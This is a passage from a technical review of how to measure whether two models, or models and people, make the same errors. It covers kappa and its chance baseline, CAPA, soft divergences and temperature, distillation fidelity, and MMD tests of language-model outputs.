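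Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP differed from the other models. Noisy Student's low κ made the number of training images an unlikely explanation. They then used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a 50-layer ResNet on the new labels, but it was no more robust to distortion than an ordinary ResNet and its errors were hardly more human-like. A ResNet trained with CLIP's method also did poorly on most distortions. They concluded that CLIP's results depended on the combination of its architecture and training objective.

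On sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue-conflict images and blurred images, more accurate networks made errors more like people's, and accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly. On the other 12 image sets, higher accuracy did not improve κ. The ceiling on κ, its highest possible value, may explain part of this difference. People were more accurate than the networks on the first five sets, so as a network improved, it came closer to human accuracy and its ceiling rose. On the other 12, networks had already overtaken people, so any further gain widened the gap and lowered the ceiling.

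The networks still shared many errors with each other, whether or not they were trained with labels. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same data find the same shortcuts, features that predict the class in the training set but fail elsewhere. If so, changing the training data should affect their errors more than changing the architecture. They compared a standard 50-layer ResNet with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same images, and with the same ResNet architecture trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

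| Images | κ with VGG-16, same training data | κ with identical ResNet, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylised images | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue conflict | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five sets, though only narrowly on silhouettes. Stylised training probably also changed the ResNet's accuracy on some of these sets, which would lower the maximum possible κ. The table may therefore overstate how much the pattern of errors changed.

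### Matching the difficulty

Distortions that were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet may be familiar to networks trained on images from across the web. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark that uses κ to compare such networks with people, therefore introduces new distortions. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the distance between image collections, was about 70 between the new images and LAION, a large web collection, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, an older benchmark of distorted images. Accuracy had levelled off across networks on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on the new images. Harder images help a comparison by κ because they produce more errors to compare.

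Images can also be too hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from 2021 and grouped the distortions by how much they impaired people. They converted each person's accuracy a to its log-odds, ln[a/(1 − a)], and scored every level of every distortion as

Δ = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / (standard deviation on undistorted images)

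The undistorted images had a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If every observer scored 70% on some distortion, its Δ would be (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6. Clustering these scores produced four groups of images: those about as easy as undistorted ones, those that were moderately hard, those that were very hard, and those on which people were at chance. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group from their comparison with networks because shared failures on unrecognisable images reveal little about how anyone recognises objects.

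They tested 31 networks of three types. Convolutional networks, such as the ResNets, build up an image from small neighbouring patches. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of an image from the early layers on. The vision-language models, versions of CLIP and BLIP, learned from images paired with text. Besides the usual κ, the researchers used misclassification agreement, which takes only the images that both observers got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong category, again corrected for chance. Unlike κ, it registers whether one observer answered "lynx" and the other "teapot" when both were wrong. With some low-contrast images, for example, people largely failed on the same ones but rarely chose the same wrong category.

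Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided each network's score with people by the score between people. On moderately hard images, vision-language models and convolutional networks came closer to the human level than vision transformers did. On very hard images, vision transformers matched the vision-language models and convolutional networks fell behind, a change in ranking that an average over all distortions would have hidden. Under strong blur and noise, the convolutional networks' κ with people dropped almost to zero.

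None of the 31 networks came close to the human level overall, though several approached it on misclassification agreement for moderately hard images. Grouping images by human difficulty equalises people's accuracy but not the networks', so the highest possible κ still differs between networks. This could explain some of the vision transformers' low scores on moderately hard images, since they were often at least as accurate as the other networks. CLIP and BLIP are much older than the leading multimodal systems of 2026, so their results may not apply to those systems.

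Tests of general-purpose vision-language models have begun to go beyond naming objects. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared models with people on six tests of reading charts and graphs. It used the Pearson correlation between a model's results on each question and the share of people who answered it correctly, rather than κ. To estimate how high this correlation could reasonably be, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants into two halves and correlated one half's results with the other's. When the researchers included questions to which a model gave only invalid responses, OpenAI's GPT-4V came closest to people on every test, but all the models' errors could still be reliably distinguished from people's.

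A correlation of this kind is not interchangeable with κ. If a model's success rate were half the human rate on every question, the correlation would be 1 despite the large gap in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation as a measure of agreement in 2020, citing earlier work on its unsuitability. However, correlation does take into account that 90% of people solved one question and 55% another, whereas κ compares one person's right and wrong answers with one model's.

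## What agreement by chance should mean

Geirhos and colleagues chose two models with independent errors as the baseline for κ. This baseline doesn't account for how hard each input is or which wrong answers the models give. With few inputs, sampling error can also make the measured κ differ substantially from its true value.

### Inputs that are hard for every model

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Both models are certain to get the easy questions right. On each hard question, each model is right with probability 0.6, independently of the other. Both accuracies are then 0.8, and the expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The actual overlap is 1 on the easy questions and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 on the hard ones, or 0.76 overall, so

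κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

The models have nothing in common except the questions they find easy. On the hard questions alone, κ is zero.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the probability that either model gets a particular input right, and let a be the average of p over all inputs, which is each model's accuracy. The chance of overlap on that input is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). After averaging over the inputs and subtracting the expected overlap, what remains is twice the variance of p. Dividing by 1 − expected, which is 2a(1 − a), gives

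κ = (variance of p across inputs) / [a(1 − a)]

In the example this is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. For models of this kind, κ is 0 only if all inputs are equally hard, and it is 1 if both models always succeed on some inputs and always fail on the rest.

Real test sets are much closer to the second case than one might expect. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers to explain why years of testing on the same images had led to so little overfitting. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the test images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a κ of about 0.6. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, at least 60 were right on 55.9%, and none was right on 4.7%.

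For part of their analysis, Mania and colleagues assumed, as in the example, that every model gets the easy images right and that the models err independently on the others. They acknowledged that real models don't fit this exactly. Under this assumption, the reported average error of 24.4% and overlap of 85% would require about 65% of the images to be easy and each model to fail on 69% of the rest. All 66 models would then almost never misclassify the same image, but they did so on about 2,350 of the 50,000. Images therefore have more than two levels of difficulty, and some are close to impossible for all of these models.

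Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) examined this pattern under more controlled conditions in *Trivial or impossible*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then trained variants that usually differed from it in one respect, such as the starting weights, the optimiser, the data order or the architecture. κ between the original network and its variants was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching to a DenseNet had about the same effect as letting the graphics card's arithmetic vary at random.

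All 13 types of network were right on 48.2% of the test images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If the images had been equally hard and the errors independent, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% and all wrong on almost none. Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with 11 networks they had chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP, a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a ResNet trained on stylised images. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

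These extremes account for much of the high κ. If the 13 ResNet variants had erred independently on the remaining 37.5% of images, the formula above would still give a κ of about 0.57. Meding and colleagues tested this by removing the images that all networks got right or all got wrong, without retraining the networks. κ fell, in many cases nearly to zero, and they concluded that the extreme images had obscured real differences between the networks.

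Their test is biased because they used the networks' own results to choose the images. With a pool of only two networks, removing every image on which both succeed or both fail would leave only disagreements, and κ would be as low as possible however similar the networks were. The bias shrinks as the pool grows, and Meding and colleagues rightly point out that two networks in a larger pool could still agree on most of the remaining images. Choosing the images with one set of networks and calculating κ for another would avoid the problem.

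### Is shared difficulty a kind of similarity?

One reply to this objection is that an image's difficulty depends on who is classifying it. Networks that rely on texture will all struggle with a cat that has the texture of a clock, while people find it easy. For any large pool of models, we can define an image's difficulty as the share of the pool that fails on it. Two models drawn at random from the pool will then err independently on each image, even if every model in the pool uses the same strategy. We therefore can't tell a shared strategy from a shared difficulty using only one pool's record of right and wrong answers, and correcting for all shared difficulty would also remove some of the similarity that κ should measure.

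Separating them requires evidence about difficulty from outside the pool. Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of images, each with one image that all networks had classified correctly and one that none had. On average, people picked the one that was easier for the networks 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, eight people rated 300 images. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on images that people judged to have a clear main category and 37% on the others. It was 61% when people judged the objects to be presented normally and 34% when they judged the presentation very odd. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the pattern.

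Meding and colleagues also found high κ on a data set of random noise. Its 100 classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied, and neighbouring classes became harder to tell apart as the variation increased. Because the difficulty is built into the data, any competent classifier would do well on the first classes and badly on the last ones, so we can infer little from a high κ about how two classifiers work.

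Shared difficulty need not undermine grounding by prediction, because a rank correlation only needs the pairs to be in the right order. Shared difficulty raises κ for every pair tested on the same inputs, but their order can stay the same if the models have similar accuracies. The absolute value is harder to interpret, because unrelated models can no longer be expected to score zero. A κ of 0.7 between two ImageNet classifiers is well above zero but ordinary for networks trained on these images. A better baseline is the κ of other pairs with the same accuracies on the same test set.

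### When two wrong answers differ

Because κ ignores which wrong answer a model gives, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). They designed it for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. CAPA keeps the form of κ but replaces both the observed and the expected overlap. For a question with n options, let p₁(k) and p₂(k) be the probabilities that the two models give to option k. Then

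observed = average over questions of [p₁(1)p₂(1) + p₁(2)p₂(2) + … + p₁(n)p₂(n)]

The sum is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the models' soft predictions are the same. If P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then

expected = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected agreement is the chance that both models are right plus the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. The second chance is calculated by assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the n − 1 wrong options. Cohen's original kappa instead uses how often each model chooses each category. Goel and colleagues rejected this because "option B" has no fixed meaning across questions.

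If only hard predictions are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. With two options, this version of CAPA equals κ, because there is only one way to be wrong. With more options, the two measures differ. In the following example, two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model gets 70 right, and there are 20 questions that both get wrong.

| Shared failures with the same wrong option | κ | CAPA |
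|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 7 of 20, about what random guessing would give | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0 of 20 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

CAPA is positive even in the last row because independent models with these accuracies would both fail on only nine questions. It therefore corrects for which wrong answer the models choose but still has the problem of shared difficulty.

The version that uses probabilities can give a model a score of zero against an exact copy of itself. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the expected agreement is also 0.68, so CAPA is zero. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA is always below 1 and approaches 1 as the models become certain of the correct answers. They don't regard this as a defect, because they want two confident models that agree to score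 higher than two less confident ones. But a low score can then reflect low confidence rather than any difference between the models. Measures of divergence, which compare soft predictions directly, always give identical models a divergence of zero.

### Do better language models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, two collections of difficult problems. They then averaged each model's CAPA with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA with one another. This trend appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It also appeared when they used hard predictions or κ, so greater confidence can't fully explain it.

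Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made the trend steeper. For example, CAPA between the Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 transformers was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the fine-tuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models' confidence, which affects CAPA even if their ranking of the options stays the same.

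Shared difficulty could produce a similar trend. On questions with ten options, for example, weak models that guess every answer have a CAPA of zero. Stronger models that all know the answers to the same half of the questions and guess on the rest have a CAPA of 0.33, although their mistakes are still random. To look for such an effect, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions. This is good evidence that difficulty does not explain the overall amount of agreement. But they averaged over all five accuracy groups, so the check does not show that better models are more alike on questions of equal difficulty.

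*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by considering only the questions that both models got wrong and measuring how often they chose the same wrong option.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option when both err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard, four options | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 3 to 10 options | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

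Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than the random rate. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other factors. One pair on Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement this close strongly suggests a common origin, but an average of 60% could have other explanations.

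One such explanation is that some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option in each four-option question attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that choose independently would then agree on 0.5625 + 2 × 0.0156, or 59%, of their shared failures, which is almost exactly the Helm average. Better models may also be better at ruling out absurd options, which would leave them with the tempting ones and raise their agreement further. The formula for CAPA also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, so the same objection applies to it. One could estimate how tempting each option is from the answers of other models, but this would also remove any misconception those models share from the measured similarity.

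Two experiments by Goel and colleagues show that CAPA carries some information that accuracy does not. In the first, nine language models judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After correcting for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between CAPA and the marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In the second, larger models were trained on answers from smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had less similar errors, with a correlation of −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy. Neither experiment shows that similar errors caused the effect. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' study predate the leading models of 2026, and multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of how people use those models.

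### How many trials κ needs

Even with the right baseline, κ is only an estimate if the test inputs are a sample. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, observed that earlier studies had reported κ without confidence intervals. They computed intervals with the bootstrap. From N trials, they drew N at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ. They repeated this many times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

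To plan experiments before any data exist, they also simulated pairs of observers. In their model, B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of trials and answers independently on the rest. If both observers have the same accuracy, κ equals the share of copied results, so a κ of 0.25 means that B copied A on a quarter of trials. The example with easy and hard questions also gave a κ of 0.25, but without copying. Either way, the models are expected to be both right on 68% of questions and both wrong on 8%, so the right and wrong answers of just two models can't show whether copying or question difficulty produced the κ.

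If the accuracies differ, κ equals the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. When a network copies people who are right on exactly half of the trials, this factor is 1 whatever the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks with people at this level of difficulty. To reduce noise, however, their general advice is to aim for about 75% accuracy and avoid more than 90%. With people at 75%, the factor would be 0.83 for a network with 60% accuracy and 1.15 for one with 85%.

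In the simulations, where the true κ was 0.5, the 95% interval with 400 trials was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021. Intervals were wider for observers who were almost always right or almost always wrong. κ also tended to come out too low in these cases, because it is zero whenever exactly one observer makes no mistakes. An observer with 99% accuracy has a 20% chance of making no mistakes in 160 trials, the size of the smallest conditions in the 2021 experiments.

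Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per classifier as a rule of thumb. Whether that is enough to distinguish two models depends on how much they differ. For observers with 75% accuracy and a κ near 0.5, the standard error of κ is about 1/√N by a standard approximation, which matches the simulated interval for 400 trials. Suppose we test two models, each on its own set of N images, to find out which is more consistent with the same person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, we need roughly the following values of N.

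| True difference in κ | Images per model |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

One thousand trials are therefore enough to distinguish models whose κ differs by about 0.13, but not models whose κ values are much closer. Testing both models on the same images usually reduces the number of trials needed, because an unusual sample of images tends to shift both κ values in the same direction. Averaging over several people also helps.

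### Rankings with error bars

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images from 2021. People's errors remained more consistent with one another than with those of any network, but each network's interval overlapped with that of the next network in the ranking. To see how stable the ranking was, Klein and colleagues compared it with 10,000 bootstrapped rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The average τ was 0.88, so on average about 94% of the 1,326 pairs kept their order and about 80 pairs reversed it. (The paper gives the share that kept their order as 88%, which is τ itself.)

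The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly reliable, but a network's position relative to its neighbours is not. However, the difference between two independent estimates of equal precision can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. A better way to test whether two particular networks differ is to bootstrap the difference between their κ values, using the same resampled images for both.

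The results were less reassuring for Brain-Score, which uses the same human data to rank networks by their behaviour. Brain-Score had not kept the networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with their copying model, assuming that each network's accuracy was in the middle of its possible range. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the other networks in the top ten could have been second.

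When researchers compare networks only with each other, they can use far more images than people could judge. With 50,000 images, the approximation above gives a standard error of about 0.0045. That is negligible when κ varies widely between pairs but, as with the disagreement rate, it can matter for networks that differ only in their training seed. If the true κ values of such pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0045, half the variance in measured κ would be noise, and a perfect measure of internal similarity would have a correlation of about 0.7 with measured κ. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because all pairs are tested on the same images and part of the noise shifts their κ values together without changing their order.

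## Hard labels or full probabilities

The disagreement rate and κ use only each model's top-ranked class, not the margin by which it ranked first. Measures based on soft predictions compare all the class probabilities, so they can detect differences that don't change the predicted label. However, much of what they detect may be a difference in confidence.

### Five measures and two opposed cases

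For one input, let p(c) and q(c) be the probabilities that two models give to class c. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the models give to any set of classes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the log-ratio of the probabilities, weighted by the first model:

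KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln[p(c)/q(c)]

Swapping p and q changes the result, and the divergence is infinite if q is zero for a class where p is not. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each model with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. One can also take a norm of the probability difference, such as the Euclidean distance √Σ[p(c) − q(c)]². The fifth measure, surrogate churn, comes from Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. It divides each probability by the model's highest one and raises the result to a power α, which is usually 1:

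SChurn(p, q) = ½ Σ |[p(c)/max p]^α − [q(c)/max q]^α|

Averaging each measure over the inputs gives its value for a whole test set. The following table shows each measure for two pairs of predictions with two classes.

| Measure | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Same label? | No | Yes |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| KL, left to right | 0.0008 | 1.57 |
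| JSD | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Surrogate churn, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The pair with different labels is far more similar than the pair with the same label on all five soft measures. Changing α can move surrogate churn towards either the soft measures or the disagreement rate. At α = 10 both pairs score about 0.33. At α = 100 the pair with different labels scores 0.98 and the pair with the same label scores 0.01, close to their disagreement rates of 1 and 0.

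In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues classify JSD, the norms and surrogate churn as black-box measures that need no correct labels. However, these measures need the model's probabilities, which many providers of language models do not reveal. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what 11 providers offered in March 2025. Four gave no probabilities, two gave them for a single token (a word or part of a word), and none gave more than the top 20. To compare two models' top-token lists, one can merge all tokens that aren't on both lists into a single category. Merging never raises total variation, KL or JSD, but it can hide differences.

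### When a small divergence guarantees the same label

A model's margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities. Suppose one model ranks class a highest with margin γ₁, and the other ranks a different class b highest with margin γ₂. Then p(a) − p(b) ≥ γ₁ and q(b) − q(a) ≥ γ₂. Adding the two and regrouping gives

[p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)] ≥ γ₁ + γ₂

The left side contains two of the differences that make up total variation, so it can't exceed 2·TV. Different labels therefore require a total variation of at least the average margin, and the labels must match whenever

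TV(p, q) < (γ₁ + γ₂)/2

In the near-tie, both margins and the total variation are 0.02, so there is no guarantee. In the other case, the average margin is 0.50, so a total variation of 0.48 is just small enough to give one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a looser version that uses the smaller margin instead of the average. It gives no guarantee in the second case because the smaller margin is only 0.02.

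Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), extends the guarantee to the other divergences. With an average margin g, the labels must match if KL is below 2g² or JSD is below g²/2. These limits are 0.5 and 0.125 for g = 0.5, but only 0.02 and 0.005 for g = 0.1.

The guarantee applies to individual inputs, so an average divergence is informative only together with the margins. If total variation averages 0.01 over a test set, it can reach 0.2 on at most 5% of inputs. If another 5% of inputs have average margins below 0.2, the disagreement rate can't exceed 10%. Agreement on labels doesn't limit total variation in the same way. With 1,000 classes, two models can choose the same label on every input while their total variation is close to 0.999, if one is certain and the other spreads its probability almost evenly across the classes.

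### The temperature problem

If we divide all of a network's class scores, or logits, by a positive number T (the temperature) before applying softmax, the probabilities change but their order does not:

p(c) = exp[z(c)/T] / Σ exp[z(k)/T]

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The predicted labels stay the same, so accuracy and κ do too.

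Suppose network A gives 0.9 to one of two classes on every image. We compare it with a copy of itself at temperature T = 2 and with network B, which gives the same probabilities as A on 95% of images and swaps them on the rest.

| Compared with A | Disagreement | Total variation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's copy at T = 2 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.020 |
| B | 5% | 0.04 | 0.018 |

By both soft measures, B is closer to A than A's own copy is. Soft measures depend on both what a model predicts and how confident it is, and a single number does not separate the two. The exponent α in surrogate churn also acts as a temperature. Since p(c)/max p equals exp[z(c) − max z], raising it to the power α has the same effect as setting T = 1/α in both models.

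Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results show how much this can matter in practice. They tried to make predictions more reproducible in two ways. One was a training term that rewards confident predictions, whatever the correct label. The other was co-distillation, which trains two networks together and penalises differences between their soft predictions. They then measured churn between independent training runs. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, a 50-layer ResNet gave these results:

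| Training | Accuracy | Disagreement | Surrogate churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 27.0% | 71.3% |
| Rewarding confidence | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.0% |
| Co-distillation | 61.6% | 21.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding confidence reduced surrogate churn by 16 points but hardly changed label disagreement, while co-distillation did nearly the opposite. On ImageNet, two versions of co-distillation had almost the same label disagreement, 11.6% and 11.5%, but surrogate churn of 18.4% and 28.7%. The version with lower surrogate churn had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the other. Someone using surrogate churn alone to choose the more reproducible version would have picked the less calibrated one.

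One remedy is to calibrate both models first by choosing the temperature for each that best fits a set of labelled examples. This removes overall differences in confidence, but those differences can matter. Suppose two networks always give the same labels and are right 80% of the time, but the first always has 95% confidence and the second 80%. Calibration would make them identical. Without calibration, a hospital that sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a doctor would review all of the second network's predictions and none of the first's.

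Calibration requires labels, and a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. Without labels, one can choose the temperature for one model that brings its predictions closest to the other model's. Reporting both this temperature and the remaining divergence separates the models' difference in confidence from other differences between their predictions.

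### Students that don't match their teachers

Knowledge distillation trains a network, the student, to reproduce the soft predictions of another, the teacher. It is a useful test of output measures because matching the teacher is the explicit goal. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) use "fidelity" to mean how well a student matches its teacher. They measured it by the share of inputs on which student and teacher predict the same label, and by the average KL divergence from teacher to student. In their main experiments, they trained the students without correct labels.

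On handwritten digits, a small student matched its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on less than 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to its training data. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, networks of this architecture trained separately on the correct labels agreed on 73.2% of CIFAR-100 test images. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that training one network to copy another adds surprisingly little agreement.

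Stanton and colleagues controlled for this more directly by training a second student in the same way but from an unrelated teacher, then comparing both students with the first teacher. When the first teacher was an ensemble, the second student often agreed with it nearly as much as the first student did. Much of the first student's agreement with its teacher must therefore come from both networks being reasonably accurate, rather than from copying.

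Fidelity and accuracy could also move in opposite directions. When teacher and student were single networks of the same kind, more training data raised fidelity but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. A perfect copy has its teacher's accuracy, so closer copying should help only where the teacher is more accurate than the student would otherwise be. Even with ensemble teachers, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated but not always the most accurate.

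Students matched their teachers poorly even when both had the same architecture, so the students' size was not the main obstacle. Neither was a shortage of suitable data, since with a five-network teacher, simple crops and flips of the training images gave 84.5% test agreement and the best of many other ways to alter them raised it to only 86%. The students did not match their teachers even on the data used for copying. In a simplified experiment with a 20-layer ResNet, agreement on the training images was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

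The teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. A student that started from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights reached nearly 100% agreement. With 25% teacher weights or less, it settled on a different and worse solution. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main problem is optimisation, because training fails to find a matching student even when one exists.

They also tested students that started from the teacher's initial weights, before its training, rather than from new random weights.

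| Student's starting weights | Agreement | KL | CKA at three depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights | 77.2% | 0.836 | 0.939, 0.925, 0.885 |
| Teacher's initial weights | 77.1% | 0.838 | 0.951, 0.937, 0.890 |

CKA rose slightly at each depth, but neither output measure improved. The rise is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of a real internal difference. A KL of 0.84 is large, though. It means that, for a class drawn from the teacher's probabilities, the student's probability was typically only about 43% of the teacher's. The 77% agreement doesn't measure the size of this gap.

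Later studies have found different relations between fidelity and accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also studied teachers and students of the same kind. Fidelity was always below 100%, but it correlated strongly and positively with the improvement from distillation across several data sets and amounts of training data. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between teacher-student agreement and the student's performance, and the correlation was negative on two sets of arithmetic problems. It is therefore unreliable to judge a student's quality by its agreement with its teacher, or to infer from high quality that it has copied the teacher.

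### Comparing generated text

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, appends one token to the text, and repeats. The simplest soft comparison is to give two models the same text, compute the divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position, and average the results. This requires a shared vocabulary and access to both models' probabilities.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) describes next-token comparison as a local notion of fidelity and instead evaluates complete responses. When the first model generates the text, the KL between whole responses is exactly the sum of the average next-token KLs at each position, so a small divergence of 0.002 per token adds up to 0.5 over 250 tokens. The sum is not exact for other text, so an average over a fixed collection of documents can misrepresent how the models' own responses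 differ.

One could count how many responses match exactly. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, this compares hard labels at every step. If two options are nearly tied at the third word, two almost identical models can pick different ones and then diverge for the rest of the response. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) also object in *Model Equality Testing* that greedy decoding checks only each distribution's most probable token, while users often sample from the whole distribution.

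Sampling creates another problem because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6, two of its answers differ 48% of the time. Its answers differ from those of a model that says "yes" with probability 0.4 only slightly more often, 52% of the time. The raw disagreement rate of 52% therefore has to be compared with each model's own rate of 48%. For long responses, exact matches are so rare that even this comparison fails. If two samples had an 80% chance of matching at each token, two 50-token responses would match in full about once in 70,000 tries.

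Comparing meaning solves part of this problem, since "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" then count as the same answer. Researchers can extract the final answer, run generated code against tests, or ask people or another model to judge whether two responses are equivalent. The measured similarity then depends on which differences the method ignores and on any mistakes the judge makes. A model can also still disagree with itself by giving answers with different meanings to the same question.

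Gao and colleagues handle sampling noise with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each model's samples with similarity between the models:

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the yes-no example gives 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. This is the squared Euclidean distance between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so one can estimate that distance from answers alone.

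For longer text, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token. To check whether an MMD could be due to chance, they compare it with MMDs between two sets of samples from the same model. With 25 prompts and ten 50-token samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the original models. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, the outputs of 11 differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

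The MMD can also serve as a distance. Among 13 language models, those from the same family were usually closer than those of similar size. Across services running a set of programming problems, differences in accuracy explained only 39% of the variation in MMD. Some pairs had similar, very low accuracy but a large MMD. For example, one service's version of a Llama model returned faulty code while a 4-bit quantised version of the same model returned nonsense, a difference that pass-or-fail tests would not detect. One weakness of the MMD is that two responses with the same meaning may match at few positions, because inserting one word at the start shifts all later tokens.

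Failing to detect a difference between two models is weak evidence that they are the same. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit quantisation in smaller models. They also trained text classifiers to tell whether a single response came from the original or the quantised model, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%. The best possible classifier would have an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of responses. Any classifier's true accuracy therefore gives a lower limit for TV, but a result near 50% may only mean that the classifier is poor.

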